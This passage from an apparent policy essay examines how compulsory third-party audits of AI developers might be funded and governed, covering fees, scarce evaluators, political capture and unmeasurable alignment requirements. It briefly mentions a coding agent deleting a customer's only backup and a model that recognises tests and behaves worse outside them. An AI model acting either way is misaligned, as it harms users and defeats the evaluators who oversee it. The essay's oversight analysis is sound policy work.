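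None of these measures creates a pooled fund to pay evaluators, as far as Kalkar and colleagues' survey and the two state texts show. Most also deal with catastrophic harm. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion of damage. A coding agent that deletes a customer's only backup falls far below that threshold, so laws of this kind would leave most of the alignment failures in public benchmarks to voluntary testing.

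### The burden on small developers

If every company pays the same compulsory fee, the usual objection that large companies can afford it and small ones can't is fair. If five developers split a $13.5 million budget equally, each would pay $2.7 million, which is 0.45% of revenue for a developer that earns $600 million a year and 0.004% for one that earns $70 billion. If the fee were instead 0.01% of revenue, the smaller developer would pay $60,000.

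A revenue threshold, like the one in Illinois, would exempt start-ups and universities. To avoid a sudden bill when a company crosses the threshold, the fund could charge the fee only on revenue above $500 million. For OpenAI and Anthropic together, this would exempt $1 billion of about $135 billion, so a 0.01% fee would raise $100,000 less.

The cost of the audit itself is harder to scale down, because many of its steps take as long in a small company as in a large one. In Illinois, where each company hires its own auditor, a $1.85 million audit would take 0.3% of the smaller developer's revenue. A pooled fund could spread this cost according to revenue, so small developers just above the threshold would probably pay less than under the existing law.

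The objection becomes more serious if the fund expands. Kalkar and colleagues want businesses that use AI in sensitive settings to contribute eventually, such as the seller of a tutoring product built on another company's model. A small education company might need a separate evaluation for each product and struggle to pay even a reduced fee. It could save some money if the model's developer had to share its test records, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

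### Too few evaluators

A law can require audits before enough auditors have been trained. The Frontier Model Forum said that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Its members would have to pay for compulsory audits, but independent researchers agree that auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues concluded that evaluators couldn't immediately provide the most demanding kind of audit to every developer, but that broad coverage with less demanding audits was likely achievable.

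Evaluators appear to have enough staff for the Illinois audits alone. METR's study at Anthropic took about half a person-year. Covering ten topics at that depth would take a little over five person-years per developer, or about 32 for six developers. Evaluators together had a few hundred specialist staff in early 2026, and the first audits are due in 2028. The work would double if the FRONTIER AI Act required audits of the same depth every six months, and the same staff also have to test new models and work inside the companies.

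Rules on independence would at first worsen the shortage of qualified people. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of them work for AI developers or have close social ties to people who do. They recommend excluding anyone who owns shares in the inspected company, or whose immediate family does. The rule is sensible, but developers pay many of their staff partly in shares, so it would exclude some of the people who know the systems best until they sold their shares.

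Lowering the standard for auditors would be a poor answer. Brundage and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator delegated more of its checks to manufacturers, until Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX crashes then killed 346 people. In a survey, 39% of the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

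A fund could help by paying for training and promising several years of work, so that evaluators can hire before audits begin. Kalkar and colleagues would also let specialists form a team, with one organisation responsible for the result. A law could at first require audits of only the most capable models, then add others as the number of evaluators grows. The EU's exemption for developers that can't find an assessor produces no money to train new ones.

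### Political control of the fund

A compulsory fee frees evaluators from depending on individual companies for money, but collecting it requires government power. Officials could then cut the fee, appoint a friendly administrator or discourage work on subjects they dislike. The PCAOB's recent budget cut and change of leadership show that this is a practical concern.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body could be outside government, which would help protect it from political changes and limits on public salaries. But their fund also needs a publicly accountable body to approve its fees each year. They acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify than financial ones, and leave the remedy to further research.

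Setting the percentage in law would make the income harder to cut, because the legislature would have to vote on any change. A reserve equal to one year's income would also help. If officials reduced a $13.5 million fee by 18.4%, as the SEC did with the PCAOB's, the fund would lose about $2.5 million a year. The reserve could cover that loss for more than five years, unless the government took the reserve as well.

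State and federal politics could also undo the audit laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a national standard. The Illinois act would let a developer follow a federal law instead, but only if that law required equivalent audits. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override some state AI laws and introduce twice-yearly audits by federally licensed IVOs. If Congress overrode the Illinois law without requiring audits, the audit requirement could disappear before the first audit.

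These dangers are a reason not to give one fund all the money for evaluation. Foundations could still pay for a test that officials had rejected, but they couldn't force a developer to provide the access needed to run it.

### Certifying what nobody can yet measure

A compulsory audit needs requirements that an auditor can check, and alignment has few of them. The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer has followed the act and its own framework. A company that promised 3,000 test runs before each release but completed only 2,500 would have broken its framework and could have to pay a penalty. A company that promised only "appropriate testing" would pass after 100 runs. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, even though the act requires them to describe how they handle all ten topics.

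An auditor can still learn from a company's records whether it tested the version it released, set its threshold before seeing the scores, withheld bad results or reported only the best of ten variants. Checking these choices doesn't require a perfect measure of alignment. But a company could do all of this properly and still release a model that recognises tests and behaves worse outside them.

Kalkar and colleagues propose separating requirements that evaluators can already check from those that lack a reliable method. The law would start with the first group and add others as researchers validated new methods. An IVO asked to judge something that nobody can yet measure would have to disclose that limitation. The fund's grants for shared methods could pay for the missing research, whereas a developer that hires its own auditor under the Illinois act has no duty to fund such research.

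A fixed plan could also discourage evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings. Under Kalkar and colleagues' design, an IVO gets paid for following its approved plan and must document and justify any change, which prevents it from quietly dropping a test that might embarrass the company. But unexpected behaviour that evaluators find while reading transcripts can be the most important result, and investigating it may require the licensing body to approve a larger budget. The reserve account could cover this work if the rules let an IVO use it quickly.

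Buyers may still mistake a passed audit for a guarantee of safety. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem in financial auditing, where the public often believes that an audit rules out fraud, although the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. California has tried to prevent this misunderstanding by requiring its agency to state prominently that publishing criteria for IVOs does not mean the state endorses any AI system.
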